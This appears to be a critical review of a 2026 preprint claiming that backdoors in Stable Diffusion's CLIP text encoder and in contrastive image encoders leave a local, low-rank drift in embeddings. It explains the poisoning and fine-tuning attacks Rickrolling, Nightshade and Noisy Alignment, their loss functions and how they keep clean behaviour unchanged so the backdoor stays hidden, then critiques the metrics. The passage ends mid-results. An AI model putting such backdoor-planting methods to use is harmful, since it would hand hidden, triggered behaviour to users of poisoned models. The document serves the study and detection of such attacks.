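# Whether backdoors leave the same geometric signature in diffusion models and in contrastive encoders such as CLIP

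## The claim and the background needed to judge it

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. It appears when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd character in a text or a small patch in an image. On other inputs, the model seems to work as before. Researchers mostly measure how reliably the trigger works and how well the model performs without it. Some instead study how the attack has rearranged the vectors that the model uses to represent texts and images.

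Encoders are networks that turn a text or an image into a vector, called its embedding. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) report that a backdoored encoder also misplaces the embeddings of certain inputs that contain no trigger. They describe this "geometric signature" as "localized, low-rank corruption" and claim that it "generalizes across different attack paradigms, including diffusion backdoors and contrastive learning attacks". Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. Contrastive learning trains encoders on matching pairs, and its best-known product is CLIP, a pair of encoders for images and text.

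"Localised" means that the damage concentrates around the target, which is the concept or style the attacker wants triggered inputs to produce. If the target is a black-and-white style, the claim predicts that the attack noticeably displaces the embedding of "a grayscale photo of a cat" but hardly moves that of "a photo of a cat". In Chen and Zhu's opening example, a user asks for a black and white photo of a cat, with no trigger in the prompt, and gets a cat in colour.

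"Low-rank" concerns direction. Define the drift of an input $x$ as the difference between its embeddings under the backdoored and the clean encoder:

$$\Delta f(x) = f_{\mathrm{bd}}(x) - f_{\mathrm{clean}}(x).$$

The drifts of many inputs can be written as the rows of a matrix. If a few directions account for nearly all the variation among the rows, the matrix is approximately low-rank. For example, the drifts (2, 1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (−2, −1, 0) differ in length and sign but lie on one line, so their matrix has rank one. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates.

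Neither property implies the other. If an attack added the same vector to every embedding, the drift would have rank one but would not be local. An attack that scattered the target's neighbours in random directions would cause local drift that was not low-rank. Chen and Zhu therefore need evidence for each property. They also add a third, that small changes of wording alter the drift more near the target than elsewhere.

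Shenyang Chen and Liuwan Zhu posted *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* as a preprint on 21 February 2026. Google Research's website lists Chen as a software engineer at Google, and Zhu is an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa. Neither the preprint's record nor Google Research's entry for the paper names a journal or conference, and the text has no link to code. As of October 2026, no revised version, released code, independent replication or published criticism had been found, so the evidence for the claim as a whole still comes only from the two authors.

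### Backdoors and poisoning

The attack Chen and Zhu rely on most comes from *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022), which also gives usable definitions. The paper defines data poisoning as manipulating a model's training data before or during training. Adversarial examples differ in that an attacker crafts them against a model that is already trained. A backdoor is a special case of targeted poisoning in which a trigger activates the planted behaviour at test time. For instance, a backdoored image classifier might assign every picture with a certain coloured patch to one class.

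*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack. In a data-poisoning attack, the victim trains the model on partly altered data. In a training-manipulation attack, the attacker also controls the training objective and then offers the finished model for download. The paper cites successful data-poisoning attacks on CLIP at a poisoning rate (the share of altered training examples) of 0.01%, compared with 1% to 10% for ordinary supervised classifiers.

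Whether an attacker only poisons the data or also controls training can affect the geometry of the embeddings. Under data poisoning, the victim's own training objective determines how the altered examples move the embeddings. An attacker who controls training can add a term to the objective that keeps the embeddings of ordinary inputs in place. Chen and Zhu call both kinds of attack "poisoning", so readers can't tell from that word alone which kind of objective shaped an encoder's embeddings.

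### How a diffusion model uses its text encoder

A text-to-image system such as Stable Diffusion has two main parts, a text encoder and a denoiser. The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens and turns them into embeddings. The denoiser, usually a neural network called a U-Net, starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, while cross-attention layers feed in the text embeddings. The denoiser works in a compressed "latent" space, and a decoder turns the result into a picture.

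To train the denoiser, developers add noise to the latent version of a real image and have the network predict that noise. The loss, as *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) defines it, is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over images, steps and noise samples:

$$L_{\mathrm{denoise}}(\theta) = \operatorname{mean}\,\bigl\lVert \hat{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t, t, h) - \epsilon \bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $\epsilon$ the true noise, $\hat{\epsilon}_\theta$ the network's prediction, and $h$ the hidden states of the text encoder. The prompt influences the picture only through $h$.

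The developers of Stable Diffusion v1.4, the version in Chen and Zhu's main experiments, did not train its text encoder with this loss. Hugging Face's *stable diffusion v1 4* model card describes "a fixed, pretrained text encoder (CLIP ViT-L/14)". The encoder at the centre of the diffusion experiments is thus CLIP's own, which was trained by contrastive learning. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX-1 also rely on a CLIP-based text encoder, though the last two add a second one, T5, which comes from language modelling.

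An attacker can plant a backdoor in the text encoder, which changes $h$ for certain prompts, or in the denoiser, which leaves $h$ unchanged but changes how the denoiser uses it. If the attacker changes only the denoiser, the drift that Chen and Zhu define is exactly zero for every prompt, because the clean and backdoored systems share the same text encoder. Chen and Zhu acknowledge this limit and write that U-Net poisoning may have a different structural signature. Their claim about "diffusion backdoors" therefore applies only to backdoors in the text encoder of a diffusion system.

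In their main attack, Struppek and colleagues fine-tune one of two copies of the CLIP text encoder. One term of the loss pulls the embedding of a triggered prompt towards the untouched copy's embedding of the attacker's target, and the other keeps prompts without a trigger close to their original embeddings. This is not a diffusion loss, because it uses no images or noise, and it is not a contrastive loss either, because it doesn't set matching pairs against mismatched ones. The altered encoder would be the same even if it were never attached to a diffusion model, and Struppek and colleagues point out that it could also be used in an image-retrieval system.

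### Contrastive learning and CLIP

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors in the same space. Its developers trained the two together on images and their captions, so that an image lands close to its own caption and away from the captions of other images. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{jk}$ be the similarity between the embedding of image $j$ and that of caption $k$. The loss, in the form that Huang and colleagues use, is

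$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{jk}/\tau}} \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{kk}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}.$$

The first sum compares each image's similarity to its own caption with its similarity to every caption in the batch. The second does the same for each caption across all the images. The learned temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

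A batch of three pairs, with invented similarities, shows how it works:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red car" | "a birthday cake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of the dog | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| photo of the car | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| photo of the cake | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

With $\tau = 0.5$, the three exponentials in the dog photo's row are 4.95, 1.49 and 1.22, so the correct caption gets a share of 4.95/7.67, or about 0.65, and contributes −log(4.95/7.67) ≈ 0.44. In the first column, the dog photo gets a share of 0.62 among the three images. Averaging over all three rows and all three columns gives a loss of about 0.46. Encoders that could not distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones would give every entry a share of one third, for a loss of log 3, or about 1.10. Training lowers the loss by raising the similarities of matching pairs, which lie on the diagonal, relative to the rest.

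Now let an attacker put a small patch on the dog photo and replace its caption with "a photo of a banana". The same loss falls when the embedding of the patched dog moves towards the banana caption and away from the car and the cake. If many poisoned pairs share the patch and little else, the patch becomes the best available guide to the caption. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) puts the attacker's aim as

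$$\mathrm{Sim}(x_b, t') \gg \mathrm{Sim}(x, t'),$$

where $x_b$ is the image with the trigger, $x$ the same image without it and $t'$ the attacker's caption. The formula contains no photographs of real bananas. Their embeddings may shift as well, because they pass through the same weights and the training pulls them towards similar captions, but the loss does not settle by how much. Somebody has to measure it.

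Contrastive learning also works without text. MoCo v2, the method Chen and Zhu use in their contrastive test, trains a single image encoder to match two altered views of the same picture. Chen and Zhu describe the test as an evaluation on a "vision-language contrastive model", but the model they specify is MoCo v2, which uses only images. Their test does not include CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions.

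### What "paradigm" can mean

A contrast between "diffusion" and "contrastive" attacks may refer to at least four things:

- the training objective that shaped the encoder, or through which the attack acts on it;
- the modality, that is, whether the encoder reads text or images;
- the component under attack: text encoder, image encoder or denoiser;
- the method of attack, whether direct fine-tuning by the attacker or poisoned data in somebody else's training run.

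Besides Rickrolling, Chen and Zhu draw on two other main attacks. Nightshade, by Shan and colleagues, poisons the training data of text-to-image models. Noisy Alignment, by Tuo Chen and colleagues, poisons the data of a contrastive image encoder. The three attacks differ in most of these respects at once.

| Attack | Loss through which it acts | Encoder reads | Component measured | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
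| Rickrolling | distance between embeddings | text | CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion v1.4 | attacker fine-tunes the encoder |
| Nightshade | diffusion loss | text | text encoder of a diffusion model | mislabelled training images |
| Noisy Alignment | contrastive loss | images | MoCo v2 image encoder | poisoned training images |

Of the three, only Nightshade acts on a text encoder through the diffusion loss. Chen and Zhu report drift in that encoder, which implies that they trained it along with the denoiser. The original training of Stable Diffusion v1.4 kept the text encoder frozen.

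If the same signature appears despite so many differences, it may be very general, which is the reading Chen and Zhu prefer. But when everything varies together, nobody can tell which differences the signature holds across. Contrastive training also produced the encoders in both Rickrolling and Noisy Alignment, which could explain a resemblance. A cleaner test of the training objective would apply one attack, with the same kind of target, to CLIP's text encoder and to an encoder such as T5 that never had contrastive training.

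Chen and Zhu's labels are nearly backwards for a reader interested in CLIP. The experiment they label as diffusion measures part of CLIP, while the one they label as contrastive learning measures a different model. Research on CLIP backdoors mostly studies the image encoder because, as Huang and colleagues note, most existing triggers are visual. A result on CLIP's text encoder after direct fine-tuning does not by itself show what happens in the image encoder after data poisoning.

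### Three objects of measurement

Studies of backdoor geometry also differ in what they measure. Some compare the representations of triggered inputs with those of ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues do this for CLIP by examining how densely other representations surround that of a poisoned image. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) pairs ordinary prompts with their triggered counterparts and tracks both through the cross-attention, latent and noise spaces of Stable Diffusion v1.5 during the diffusion process. The two paths separated under all five attacks tested, although the timing varied by attack.

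Chen and Zhu's central measurements use trigger-free inputs near the target, such as the grayscale prompts. The measurements require a clean copy of the encoder for comparison, which a user who has downloaded a suspect model may not have.

Backdoors can share a signature in triggered inputs even where the trigger-free signature is absent. In all five attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5, triggered prompts leave the normal path. The five include Rickrolling, which alters the text encoder, as well as BadT2I and EvilEdit, which Chen and Zhu class as denoiser-side attacks. An attack confined to the denoiser causes no drift in the text encoder. Conversely, ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data moves trigger-free embeddings without any trigger. In Rickrolling, the attacker trains triggered prompts to land near the target, so finding them there only confirms that the attack worked. Movement of "grayscale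 photo" is more informative, because the attacker's loss includes a term to prevent it.

Other researchers look at the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *STEDiff* (Pan et al., 2026) detects backdoored diffusion models partly from a pattern in the weights and partly from behaviour across time steps, and reports a detection rate of up to 99.8%. A detection rate does not measure what happens to a prompt without the trigger.

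"Low-rank" can be confusing here because researchers use it for both weights and embeddings. Chen and Zhu write in an appendix of a "low-rank change in the text encoder" and cite work on low-rank weight updates, but they analyse the difference between hidden representations, layer by layer. The rank of a weight change is only loosely related to the rank of the resulting change in representations. In a single linear layer, a weight change $\Delta W$ shifts the output for input $x$ by $\Delta W x$, and over a set of inputs the rank of these shifts cannot exceed either the rank of $\Delta W$ or the number of independent directions among the inputs. A full-rank weight change can therefore produce low-rank drift when the inputs are very similar, as twenty variants of "grayscale photo" are. In a deep network, the later, nonlinear layers can also spread a low-rank change in one layer over many directions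 of the final embedding.

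## The theoretical argument for a local, low-rank change

Chen and Zhu began by applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the drifts of many prompts under Rickrolling. The drifts of black-and-white prompts spread along a few directions, while those of neutral prompts stayed close together. To explain this pattern, they proposed a model they call a target-centred local deformation. Because they fitted the model to the pattern, the pattern can't also count as a test of the model.

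### A linear model of drift

Let $x_0$ be an anchor, a prompt that expresses the target, such as "a black and white photo of a cat". Let $x = x_0+\delta$ be a neighbour, a prompt with a slightly different meaning. Chen and Zhu approximate the neighbour's drift with a first-order Taylor expansion:

$$\Delta f(x) \approx J_\Delta\,\delta + \Delta f(x_0).$$

The second term is the anchor's drift, which every neighbour shares. In the first term, $J_\Delta$ is the drift's Jacobian at the anchor, a matrix that gives the rate at which each drift coordinate changes with each input coordinate. It equals the backdoored encoder's Jacobian minus the clean encoder's, so it describes how the attack changed the encoder's response to small changes in input.

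A two-dimensional example shows what the model can produce. Suppose the anchor does not drift at all and

$$J_\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A neighbour at $\delta = (0.1, 0)$ then drifts by (0.2, 0.1), one at (−0.3, 0) drifts by (−0.6, −0.3), and one at (0, 0.1) does not drift. These drifts all lie on one line, so they have rank one. But the expansion also holds for a Jacobian with 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, which would spread the drifts in every direction. Low rank is therefore an extra assumption about $J_\Delta$ that needs its own evidence.

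Taylor's theorem justifies the expansion for smooth functions and small enough steps. A prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens, so adding $\delta$ to it only makes sense in a continuous space, such as the space of token embeddings. Chen and Zhu don't specify which space they use, and they don't bound the error for a step as large as replacing "grayscale" with "monochrome".

The linear model does not explain locality either. In it, drift grows with distance from the anchor along any direction that $J_\Delta$ does not map to zero. For damage to concentrate around the target, drift must fall off again further out, which a first-order expansion cannot describe.

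### The two competing objectives

To explain why the damage stays near the target, Chen and Zhu turn to the attacker's two aims in training, attraction of triggered inputs and preservation of clean ones. Struppek and colleagues give each aim its own term in Rickrolling's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_{w}\, d\bigl(E(w), \tilde{E}(w)\bigr)}_{\text{preservation}} + \beta\, \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_{v}\, d\bigl(E(y_t), \tilde{E}(v\oplus t)\bigr)}_{\text{attraction}},$$

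where $E$ is the untouched encoder, $\tilde{E}$ the copy under attack, $w$ and $v$ ordinary captions, $v \oplus t$ a caption with the trigger inserted, and $y_t$ the text that expresses the target. The distance $d$ is negative cosine similarity, and the weight $\beta$ is 0.1.

According to Chen and Zhu, preservation keeps the target's displacement small, while the embeddings around it "must accommodate the convergence of backdoored samples". The shared term $\Delta f(x_0)$ is then small and the Jacobian term dominates. They say this "typically" happens but don't derive it, and the loss does not imply it.

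The preservation term averages over captions from a large web dataset and protects the target, "black and white photo", no more than neighbours such as "grayscale photo". The two objectives also don't conflict in principle, because different prompts can have the same embedding. An ideal encoder could minimise both terms by mapping every triggered prompt to its target embedding and leaving the embeddings of trigger-free prompts unchanged.

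Any drift must therefore come from the way training reaches its solution. The encoder uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that moves one prompt usually moves others. In a single linear layer the effect is easy to calculate. Take one gradient step of size $\eta$ on a triggered input $a$, and let $e$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The step changes the weight matrix by $-\eta\, e a^{\top}$, and so it moves the output for any other input $b$ by

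$$-\eta\,(a\cdot b)\,e.$$

Every other input moves along the same line, by an amount proportional to its overlap with the triggered input. In this simple case the drift is low-rank, and it is also local if the target's neighbours overlap with triggered inputs more than other prompts do. That condition is a better candidate for the missing step than crowding around the target, but it may not hold in a deep network trained for many steps, so it needs to be measured there.

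Locality could also simply result from gaps in the attacker's data. Chen and Zhu argue that earlier evaluations missed the damage because the target concept makes up a negligible share of general test captions. If the concept is just as rare among the captions in the preservation term, the attacker's loss only weakly protects prompts about it. Rare prompts unrelated to the target would then drift as well.

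### How Chen and Zhu measure the change

Because theory does not establish the size or rank of $J_\Delta$, Chen and Zhu estimate both from samples. For each anchor $x_0$ they generate $M$ neighbours $x_1, \dots, x_M$. In the style attacks they keep the subject and swap the descriptor, so "a grayscale photo of a cat" becomes "a monochrome photo of a cat". In the dog attack they keep the descriptor and swap the subject, for instance "a puppy" for "a husky". They draw the anchors from a pool of 120 prompts, whereas the theory expands around a single target.

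**Local sensitivity.** The metric $g$ compares how much the drift changes between an anchor and its neighbours with how far apart the clean encoder places them:

$$g(x_0) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\lVert \Delta f(x_i)-\Delta f(x_0)\rVert}{\lVert f_{\mathrm{clean}}(x_i)-f_{\mathrm{clean}}(x_0)\rVert+\varepsilon}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose two neighbours lie at clean distances of 0.5 and 1.0 from the anchor, and their drifts differ from the anchor's by 0.1 and 0.3. The ratios are then 0.2 and 0.3, and $g$ is 0.25. Each ratio also limits how much the attack can have changed that neighbour's distance from the anchor. If the ratio is 0.2, the distance in the backdoored encoder is between 0.8 and 1.2 times the clean distance.

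**Explained variance ratio.** EVR@k measures how far the differences in drift concentrate along $k$ directions. Chen and Zhu form a residual matrix $R(x_0)$ whose $i$-th row is $\Delta f(x_i)-\Delta f(x_0)$, compute its singular values $s_1 \ge \dots \ge s_r$, and take the share of the first $k$ in the sum of their squares:

$$\mathrm{EVR@}k = \frac{s_1^2+\dots+s_k^2}{s_1^2+\dots+s_r^2}.$$

Each squared singular value is the sum of the rows' squared lengths along one of a set of perpendicular directions, ordered from the largest sum to the smallest. For the four residual rows (3, 0, 0), (4, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the sum is 9 + 16 = 25 along the first direction and 1 along each of the other two, so EVR@1 is 25/27, or about 0.93. If the rows spread equally in all three directions, EVR@1 would be 1/3. Chen and Zhu report EVR@2, which is 26/27 for the four rows above and 2/3 for the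 equal spread.

**Semantic Drift Score.** The score of a single prompt is one minus the cosine similarity of its two embeddings:

$$\mathrm{SDS}(x) = 1-\cos\bigl(f_{\mathrm{clean}}(x), f_{\mathrm{bd}}(x)\bigr).$$

If an attack turns (1, 0) into (0.8, 0.6), the cosine similarity is 0.8 and the score is 0.2. An attack that turns (1, 0) into (2, 0) scores zero, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. For embeddings of unit length, the squared length of the drift is twice the score.

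**Change in CLIP similarity.** The last metric concerns the images. Chen and Zhu generate one image with the clean system and one with the backdoored system, using the same random seed, and have an untouched CLIP model rate how well each matches the prompt:

$$\Delta s(x) = s(x, I_{\mathrm{bd}})-s(x, I_{\mathrm{clean}}).$$

If the similarity falls from 0.31 to 0.25, $\Delta s$ is −0.06. CLIP similarities are not comparable across prompts, so Chen and Zhu set no threshold for damage. They compare the distributions for target-related and neutral prompts and test the difference in means with Welch's t-test, which allows unequal variances. The metric applies only to systems that generate images from prompts, so it has no counterpart for MoCo v2.

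### What the formulas build in

The effects described here come from an analysis of the formulas and of the prompt lists in Chen and Zhu's appendix. Chen and Zhu do not discuss these effects, and nobody has measured how large they are.

The denominator of $g$ is small when an anchor and its neighbours are near-synonyms. The six black-and-white descriptors include "black and white photo" and "black-and-white photo", which differ only in their hyphens, while the six neutral descriptors include "portrait photo", "close-up photo" and "studio photo", which describe different pictures. If the drift changes by 0.05 between two prompts in each group, the ratio is 0.5 for a clean distance of 0.1 and 0.125 for a clean distance of 0.4. Even random noise of equal size on every embedding would produce a higher $g$ among the closer prompts. Researchers could separate the effect of a larger change in drift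 from that of a smaller clean distance by reporting the numerator alone, or by comparing neighbourhoods with equal clean distances.

The number of distinct neighbours limits how low EVR can go. With six descriptors, an anchor has at most five different neighbours, whose residuals can span at most five directions, so EVR@2 cannot fall below 2/5, however many coordinates the embeddings have. A dog anchor can have 19 different neighbours, which lowers the floor to 2/19, or about 0.11. An EVR@2 of 0.4 would therefore be the minimum for a style but a sign of some concentration for a dog. There are also six neutral descriptors, so the floor cannot explain a gap between them and the black-and-white prompts, but near-synonyms can. In the linear model the residuals are $J_\Delta\delta_i$, so if the steps $\delta_i$ point in only two or three directions, the residuals do too, whatever the attack did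 to $J_\Delta$. Computing the same ratio on the clean encoder's differences, $f_{\mathrm{clean}}(x_i)-f_{\mathrm{clean}}(x_0)$, would show how much concentration the prompts themselves produce.

Chen and Zhu optionally append a random suffix such as "cinematic lighting" to the neighbours, with a default probability of 0.7. Suffixes lengthen the clean steps and create more distinct neighbours, which weakens both effects. They may also set the anchor, which has no suffix, apart from its neighbours. This separation can raise EVR@1 because the rows of $R$ are differences from the anchor's drift, not from the average drift. For example, if the drifts of four neighbours are perpendicular unit vectors and the anchor's drift is a vector of length 2 perpendicular to all of them, the squared singular values are 17, 1, 1 and 1, so EVR@1 is 0.85. Subtracting the neighbours' average instead would give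 1/3.

Neither $g$ nor EVR measures movement that a whole neighbourhood shares. If an attack shifts the anchor and all its neighbours by the same vector, every residual is zero, so $g$ is zero and EVR is undefined, although the Semantic Drift Score may be large. Chen and Zhu often describe neighbourhoods as drifting "coherently", but only the score would detect a perfectly coherent shift.

The score has a different weakness under Rickrolling, where the preservation term minimises almost the same quantity on ordinary captions. Low scores on ordinary prompts show that the attacker's training worked as intended, but they do not guarantee that the encoder still represents those prompts in the same way. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared language models before and after ordinary fine-tuning on four tasks. The cosine similarity of the raw activations stayed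 above 0.960, equivalent to a score below 0.04. Similarities for the same activations were as low as 0.557 when measured with a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation using a few active features out of many.

A signature of backdoors should also be weaker or absent after harmless training. In support of low rank, Chen and Zhu cite research on low-rank adaptation and on the small number of dimensions that fine-tuning needs. Those findings concern ordinary fine-tuning, so they give as much reason to expect low-rank change in a harmless model as in a backdoored one. In *Behemoth* (2026), a benchmark for removing knowledge from language models, fewer than 40 of 256 directions captured 95% of the change in a layer's weights when fine-tuning made a single edit. A backdoor is also a single new association, so its low rank could reflect the narrowness of the task.

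Rank measures can also mislead in the other direction. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) counted the singular values above 1% of the largest in a language model's weight update. The count was 97% of full rank, compared with 99.6% for the difference between two random initialisations, which is pure noise. Both papers concern weights, whose rank need not match that of the drift, but they show why an EVR value means little without a baseline.

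Chen and Zhu fine-tuned a clean encoder on general image-caption data as a harmless reference, but they used it only to measure the change in CLIP similarity. A closer control would train the encoder on an equally narrow and harmless association. One candidate comes from Struppek and colleagues, who also use their procedure to make an encoder forget words linked to nudity. If that edit changes $g$ and EVR in the same way as a backdoor does, the metrics detect narrow fine-tuning and cannot identify an attack.

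### Alignment and compression in contrastive attacks

For the contrastive side of their claim, Chen and Zhu rely on a calculation by Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*. It starts from a loss that an attacker with full control of training could use. Let $u$ be the embedding of a reference image from the target class, scaled to unit length, and let $v$ be the embedding of an unrelated image with the trigger on it. The calculation splits $v$ into a part along $u$ and a part perpendicular to it:

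$$v = \alpha u + v_\perp, \qquad \alpha = v\cdot u.$$

The loss is one minus the cosine similarity of $v$ and $u$, which becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}} = 1-\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}}.$$

The loss falls when $\alpha$ grows, which Chen and colleagues call alignment. As long as $\alpha$ is positive, the loss also falls when $v_\perp$ shrinks, which they call compression. If the unrelated image shows a panda, $v_\perp$ contains most of what marks it as a panda, and training removes that information. Many different triggered images then cluster tightly around the target direction.

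With $v$ at unit length as well, the loss is simply $1-\alpha$:

| Alignment $\alpha$ | Length of $v_\perp$ | Share of squared length outside the target direction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 64% | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 9.75% | 0.05 |

For unit vectors, $\alpha^2+\lVert v_\perp\rVert^2=1$, so alignment and compression describe the same change. The algebra is sound for this loss, but an attacker who can only poison data cannot apply the loss directly. Noisy Alignment approximates it by placing a triggered image and a target image side by side in one picture.

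### From triggered images to trigger-free neighbours

Chen and Zhu argue that this collapse spreads beyond the trigger to whole neighbourhoods of the target, and that it is the same low-rank deformation they find in text encoders. The argument from the calculation to that conclusion has two gaps.

Collapsed embeddings do not imply low-rank drift. Suppose the clean encoder places three triggered images at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the backdoored encoder places all three at (1, 0, 0). Their drifts are (0, 0, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), which span two independent directions, the same number that the clean embeddings vary along. In general, when inputs collapse to a single point, each row of the residual matrix is the clean difference with its sign reversed. EVR is then the same as for the clean embeddings, and $g$ equals 1 apart from the small constant $\varepsilon$. Researchers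 therefore have to test for low-rank drift using the drift vectors themselves rather than infer it from a narrow cluster of embeddings.

The second gap is that the calculation includes only triggered images and their reference images, not trigger-free images near the target, such as an ordinary bird when the target is a lorikeet. Connecting the two requires a further premise. The linear-layer calculation suggests a possible one, that the bird moves with the triggered images if its internal representation overlaps with theirs. Early in training, the representation of a panda with a patch overlaps little with that of a bird, but the overlap in the later layers may be much larger once the attack has pulled triggered images in among target images.

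Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, took clean images of the target class, found each one's nearest neighbours in the encoder's feature space, and counted how many were poisoned. For MoCo on a 100-class dataset, about 31% of the neighbours were poisoned, roughly the same share as came from the target class itself. In comparable attacks on supervised classifiers, poisoned images were no closer to the target class than images of other classes were. In contrastive encoders, poisoned and target-class images were also mixed together in intermediate layers.

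An earlier paper by largely the same group offers a partial proof. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, assume that a triggered image's embedding is a weighted mix of the image's own embedding and the trigger's, with weight $m$ on the trigger. They also assume that the encoder gives two altered views of one picture nearly the same embedding, with an error of at most $\epsilon$, and that it spreads unrelated pictures evenly over a sphere. Under these assumptions, the expected similarity between a triggered image from another class and a clean target image is at least

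$$m-\frac{\epsilon}{2(1-m)}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this bound is 0.40 at $m = 0.5$, peaks at about 0.55 near $m = 0.78$, and falls back to 0.40 at $m = 0.9$. A trigger that is too strong obscures the features that link the poisoned images to the target class.

Both results make the missing premise more plausible for contrastive attacks and suggest that the signature should be weaker in supervised ones. But high similarity shows only that triggered and target images ended up close together. It doesn't show whether only the triggered images moved or the target images moved as well. Neither paper compares the positions of clean target images in the backdoored encoder with their positions in a clean one, which is necessary to establish drift.

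### Whether contrastive training preserves clean embeddings

Chen and Zhu's account also needs something in training that preserves the model's behavior on clean inputs. In Rickrolling, the attacker adds a loss term that ties each caption to its original embedding. Noisy Alignment has no such term. Chen and colleagues write its poisoning objective as the usual contrastive loss on clean images, plus the same loss on pairs that match a triggered image with a target image.

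The clean part of that objective depends only on how similar embeddings are to one another, so rotating the entire embedding space leaves it unchanged. Clean data can preserve which images resemble which, but not where any image is located. When the victim trains from scratch, there is also no earlier encoder to preserve. The clean encoder in the comparison comes from a separate training run, and Chen and Zhu had to align its coordinates with the poisoned encoder's before comparing embeddings. The assumption that the target stays nearly fixed therefore has no direct equivalent here.

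Negatives, the mismatched images that a contrastive loss pushes apart, might still hold neighbours in place, but they could equally displace them. Once triggered images lie among target images, the loss treats many of those target images as negatives and pushes them away. The attack does not depend on negatives, since Chen and colleagues also report success against BYOL and SimSiam, which train on matching pairs only.

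They report that an earlier poisoning attack, CorruptEncoder, reached a success rate of 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs and then often declined. They conjecture that the pressure to spread embeddings evenly weakens the association between the trigger and the target. However, the decline occurred with BYOL as well as MoCo v2, and BYOL has no negatives to create that pressure directly. Measuring how far trigger-free neighbours drift under SimCLR and BYOL, with the same poisoned images, would help show whether negatives restrain the drift or add to it.

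## Experiments on diffusion models

Chen and Zhu test their account mainly on Rickrolling, which fine-tunes the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4. They use the variant that adds an attribute to triggered prompts without otherwise changing their content. They freeze the denoiser and the image decoder, so any difference between the clean and backdoored systems must come from the text encoder.

They plant backdoors for three targets, which are a black-and-white style, a blurry style and the concept of a dog. For each style, they write 120 trigger-free prompts by pairing 20 everyday subjects, such as a woman, a city and a cake, with six descriptors of the style. Another 120 prompts, used as controls, pair the same subjects with neutral descriptors. The dog prompts pair 20 dog-related subjects, including puppies and several breeds, with the neutral descriptors. For each prompt, the clean and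 backdoored systems use the same random seed, so they start from the same noise.

### Drift near a style and near an object

Target-related prompts drifted more than controls for all three targets. Their mean Semantic Drift Score was 9.43 times the control mean for black and white, 3.17 times for blur and 1.50 times for the dog.

These ratios support localisation, most strongly for black and white, but they do not show how far the embeddings moved. For the variant of Rickrolling that replaces the whole prompt, Struppek and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between the clean and backdoored embeddings of ordinary captions, a drift score of 0.02. If the controls in the black-and-white experiment drifted by the same amount, the ratio of 9.43 would give the target-related prompts an average score of about 0.19. If the controls drifted a tenth as much, that average would be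 only 0.019.

Struppek and colleagues also ran their procedure without the attraction term, which creates the backdoor. The similarity was then 0.99, so the training moved ordinary embeddings slightly even without an attack. An encoder trained this way would be a useful control for Chen and Zhu because its training lacks only that term. If "grayscale photo" drifted more than "studio photo" in that encoder too, the backdoor could not account for the whole ratio.

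In the same set of experiments, Struppek and colleagues varied $\beta$, the weight on attraction. The average similarity on ordinary captions stayed at 0.98 for values from 0.05 to 1, then fell to 0.90 at 5 and 0.40 at 10. Chen and Zhu attribute the damage to competition between attraction and preservation. If they are right, drift near the target should grow with $\beta$ even where the average hardly changes. Measuring that drift at different values of $\beta$ would test their theory, but Chen and Zhu do not vary $\beta$.

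The scores of target-related prompts also have long upper tails, while those of the controls cluster tightly. Chen and Zhu suggest that the most displaced prompts align with "toxic directions" of the Jacobian, but they do not check whether this alignment predicts a prompt's drift. Because a long tail can inflate a mean, a ratio of medians would better describe the typical prompt. Still, their cumulative curves show a shift across the black-and-white prompts as a group, which a few outliers could not produce.

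Chen and Zhu again plot cumulative curves for local sensitivity and EVR@2. Style neighbourhoods score higher than controls on both metrics, which agrees with the theory. However, Chen and Zhu give no averages or significance tests for either metric, and near-synonyms among the style descriptors could account for part of the gap.

### What happens to the images

A displaced embedding matters to a user only if it changes the picture, so Chen and Zhu compare the change in CLIP similarity, $\Delta s$, between target-related and control prompts. For the black-and-white backdoor, $\Delta s$ stayed near zero for the control prompts, while the target-related prompts lost more similarity ($t = -3.61$, $p < 0.001$).

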